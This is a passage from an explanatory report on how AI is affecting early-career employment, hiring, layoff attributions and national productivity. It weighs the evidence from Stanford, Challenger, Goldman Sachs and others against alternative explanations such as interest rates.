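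The firm may also no longer need a junior for the task. *In AI-exposed jobs, only the youngest workers are losing ground* (Olson, 2026) gives the Stanford economists' explanation. Beginners rely mostly on codified knowledge, the kind found in rules and textbooks, which AI models handle well. Experienced workers rely more on tacit knowledge, the judgment they pick up on the job. A senior accountant who used to give a routine reconciliation to a trainee can give it to the AI assistant instead, and has to check the result either way.

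This could eventually hurt employers, because experienced accountants start out as trainees. But no single firm has much reason to worry, since it can hope to hire people other firms have trained.

Whether AI has caused the decline is still disputed. Critics quoted by Fortune (2026) blamed interest rates, overhiring by tech companies and distortions left by the pandemic. Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, argued that beginners were struggling because companies were hiring and firing few people overall.

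Olson reports that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 7 percent in the jobs least exposed to AI, nearly 20 percentage points better than in the most exposed, so a weak job market for young people doesn't fully explain the decline. The Stanford economists also controlled for shocks to individual firms, which removes the effect of any cutback that hit everyone at a company equally. But the Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and high rates may have led software companies to cut their junior programmers first, which would look very much like an effect of AI. AI probably explains part of the decline by now, but the payroll data don't show how much.

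Recruitment figures fit the same pattern but do not resolve the dispute. Sherwood News' *Big Tech isn't hiring like it used to* cited the venture capital firm SignalFire, which found that the largest tech companies hired 25 percent fewer new graduates in 2024 than the year before, but 27 percent more people with two to five years of experience. Overhiring alone would not obviously explain that difference, but a company that has just cut staff may well prefer people who need no training.

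Layoffs are a worse guide than hiring to AI's effect on jobs, because an executive who hired too many people in 2021 would prefer to attribute cuts to AI. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, counts the reasons employers give for job cuts. In *AI was the top reason cited for US job cuts*, Rim (2026) reported that employers cited AI for 38,579 of 97,006 cuts in May 2026, and warned Sherwood's readers that AI might be a more investor-friendly name for ordinary cost-cutting. By August, the number of cuts attributed to AI that year had reached 112,000, The Irish Times (2026) reported. Oxford Economics, a forecasting firm, had voiced the same suspicion as Rim in January, telling clients that some firms were trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

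Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 businesses that use its Claude models. The interviewees reported few layoffs but less hiring. All the businesses were Anthropic customers, so the interviews can't show how common this is. But they make the Stanford result easier to believe, because a company that shrinks by not replacing people will cut its youngest workers' share of the payroll without announcing a layoff.

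### The national figures

If AI were making millions of people more productive, the gains should eventually appear in national productivity statistics, which measure economic output per hour worked. By 2026, several prominent economists thought the gains had begun to appear there.

Alex Imas, an economist who keeps a running review of the evidence, first wrote that the gains in small studies were not yet visible in national data. He changed his mind in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the US figures. Imas added in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that Jason Furman, who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, now agreed with Brynjolfsson that the data reflected a boost from AI. Imas cautioned that this was not the final word.

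US productivity grew 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, according to the AI training company SmarterX. Part of the improvement came from statisticians revising job growth down by 403,000 while output held up, since the same output from fewer workers means higher productivity. But the country has roughly 159 million payroll jobs, so the revision added only about a quarter of a percentage point, and something else must explain most of the acceleration.

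It is much harder to show that this other factor was AI, because there is no United States without ChatGPT to compare with the real one. Productivity also rises when companies cut surplus staff, so the simplest measure, revenue per employee, can mislead. Sherwood News reported in 2025 that Klarna, a Swedish payments firm, had boasted of a 154 percent rise in revenue per employee over two years, during which it cut its workforce by about 40 percent. Even if revenue had not grown, that cut would have raised revenue per employee by 67 percent. Meanwhile, Klarna's quarterly loss more than doubled, and after complaints about its customer-service chatbot it decided to bring back some human agents.

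In the same month that Imas changed his mind, Goldman Sachs analysts reported no meaningful effect of AI on productivity across the economy, though they did find gains of around 30 percent in customer support and software development. Fortune (2026) also reported their finding that 70 percent of management teams at S&P 500 companies had discussed AI on their quarterly calls with investors, while 10 percent had quantified its effect in a particular use and 1 percent had quantified its effect on earnings.

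The delay has a precedent. Imas recalls that Robert Solow complained in 1987 that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s. Workers may not know how to use a new tool well, or their firms may not have reorganized around it. Another obstacle is Baumol's cost disease. As some industries become more efficient, a growing share of spending and jobs goes to the ones that don't, such as nursing or haircuts, and these hold down average productivity growth.

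By November 2026, productivity gains were concentrated in a few AI-heavy American industries, where output per worker was rising fast while payrolls shrank, according to Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* (2026). Goldman research cited by the magazine suggests that wider job losses tend to come in a recession, when companies make the staff cuts they have put off.
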